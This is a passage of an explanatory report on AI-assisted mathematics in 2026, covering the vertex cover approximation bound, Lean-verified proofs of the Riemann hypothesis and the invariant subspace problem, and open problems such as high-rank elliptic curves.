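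Suppose a museum wants to post guards at the junctions of its corridors so that every corridor has a guard at at least one end. Finding the smallest number of guards is very hard when the museum is large, but an easy method never uses more than twice that number. The museum picks any corridor without a guard, posts one at each end, and repeats this until every corridor has a guard. No two of the chosen corridors share a junction, so any plan needs a separate guard for each of them, and this method uses two.

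The conjecture implies that no fast method can guarantee any factor below 2, such as 1.9 times the minimum, unless P = NP. If P = NP, fast methods would exist for a huge range of problems that seem to have none. The conjecture also implies similar limits for many other problems.

OpenAI published a Lean version of the proof. Aaronson reported in October that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thought the proof contained a completely new construction. That counts against the idea that models can only repeat patterns of reasoning from their training data. Mirzadeh and colleagues had proposed this idea in 2024 about the models of that time.

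### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the prime numbers, which thin out irregularly as numbers get larger. A formula gives a good estimate of how many primes there are up to any large number. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that a related function, the zeta function, meets a condition that would keep the true count very close to the estimate.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had found with Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Alpöge released the proof as Lean code instead of a paper in English. The code has 17 million lines, probably more than people have ever written in Lean.

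The next day, the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct and explained how it had passed all four checks:

| Check | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The statement is right | It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
| The code compiles | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same proof file |
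| The code proves that statement | Two independent tools compared the proved theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical |
| The proof is valid | Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted it, including two that come with a proof that they cannot accept a false one |

The checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not have affected them. The verification could be done in a day, without anyone having to understand the argument.

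Understanding the argument will take longer. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a human-readable version, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians value proofs partly for the ideas they can reuse, but for now the Lean code offers little more than certainty that the theorem is true.

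According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the work on this proof rather than getting it from Claude with a single prompt. He started with an easier version of the problem, then moved to a setting in which he hoped to combine two ideas. He credited Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. The result shows what an expert and a model can do together, but not how much the model could have done alone.

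### The invariant subspace problem

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, with a proof that settles the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space while respecting addition and scaling. On a finite-dimensional complex space with at least two dimensions, every operator maps some line through the origin into itself. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space likewise maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself.

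Claude's paper shows that the answer is no by building an operator without such a subspace. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in December that an internal Anthropic model had found the argument, the company's researchers had confirmed it, and a formal version had passed computer checks. The paper is five pages long, so a specialist can read it in full, and it does not raise the same worry about proofs that nobody understands.

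### Problems that remain open

Some of the most famous problems, including P versus NP and the Hodge conjecture, were still unsolved in late November 2026. This is weak evidence of a shortcoming in the models, since no person has solved them either.

A more specific limit appears in the search for elliptic curves of high rank, which Quanta Magazine described in November 2026. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as

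$$y^2 = x^3 - 2$$

One solution in fractions is $x = 3$, $y = 5$. The tangent to the curve at that point meets the curve again at $x = 129/100$, $y = 383/1000$ (up to a change of sign), and drawing more lines like this gives infinitely many more solutions. The rank, which is 1 for this curve, is the number of independent starting solutions that can produce infinitely many others.

Between August and November 2026, people using AI raised the record for the rank of an elliptic curve from at least 29 to at least 32. Their searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Mathematicians still don't know whether ranks can grow without limit.
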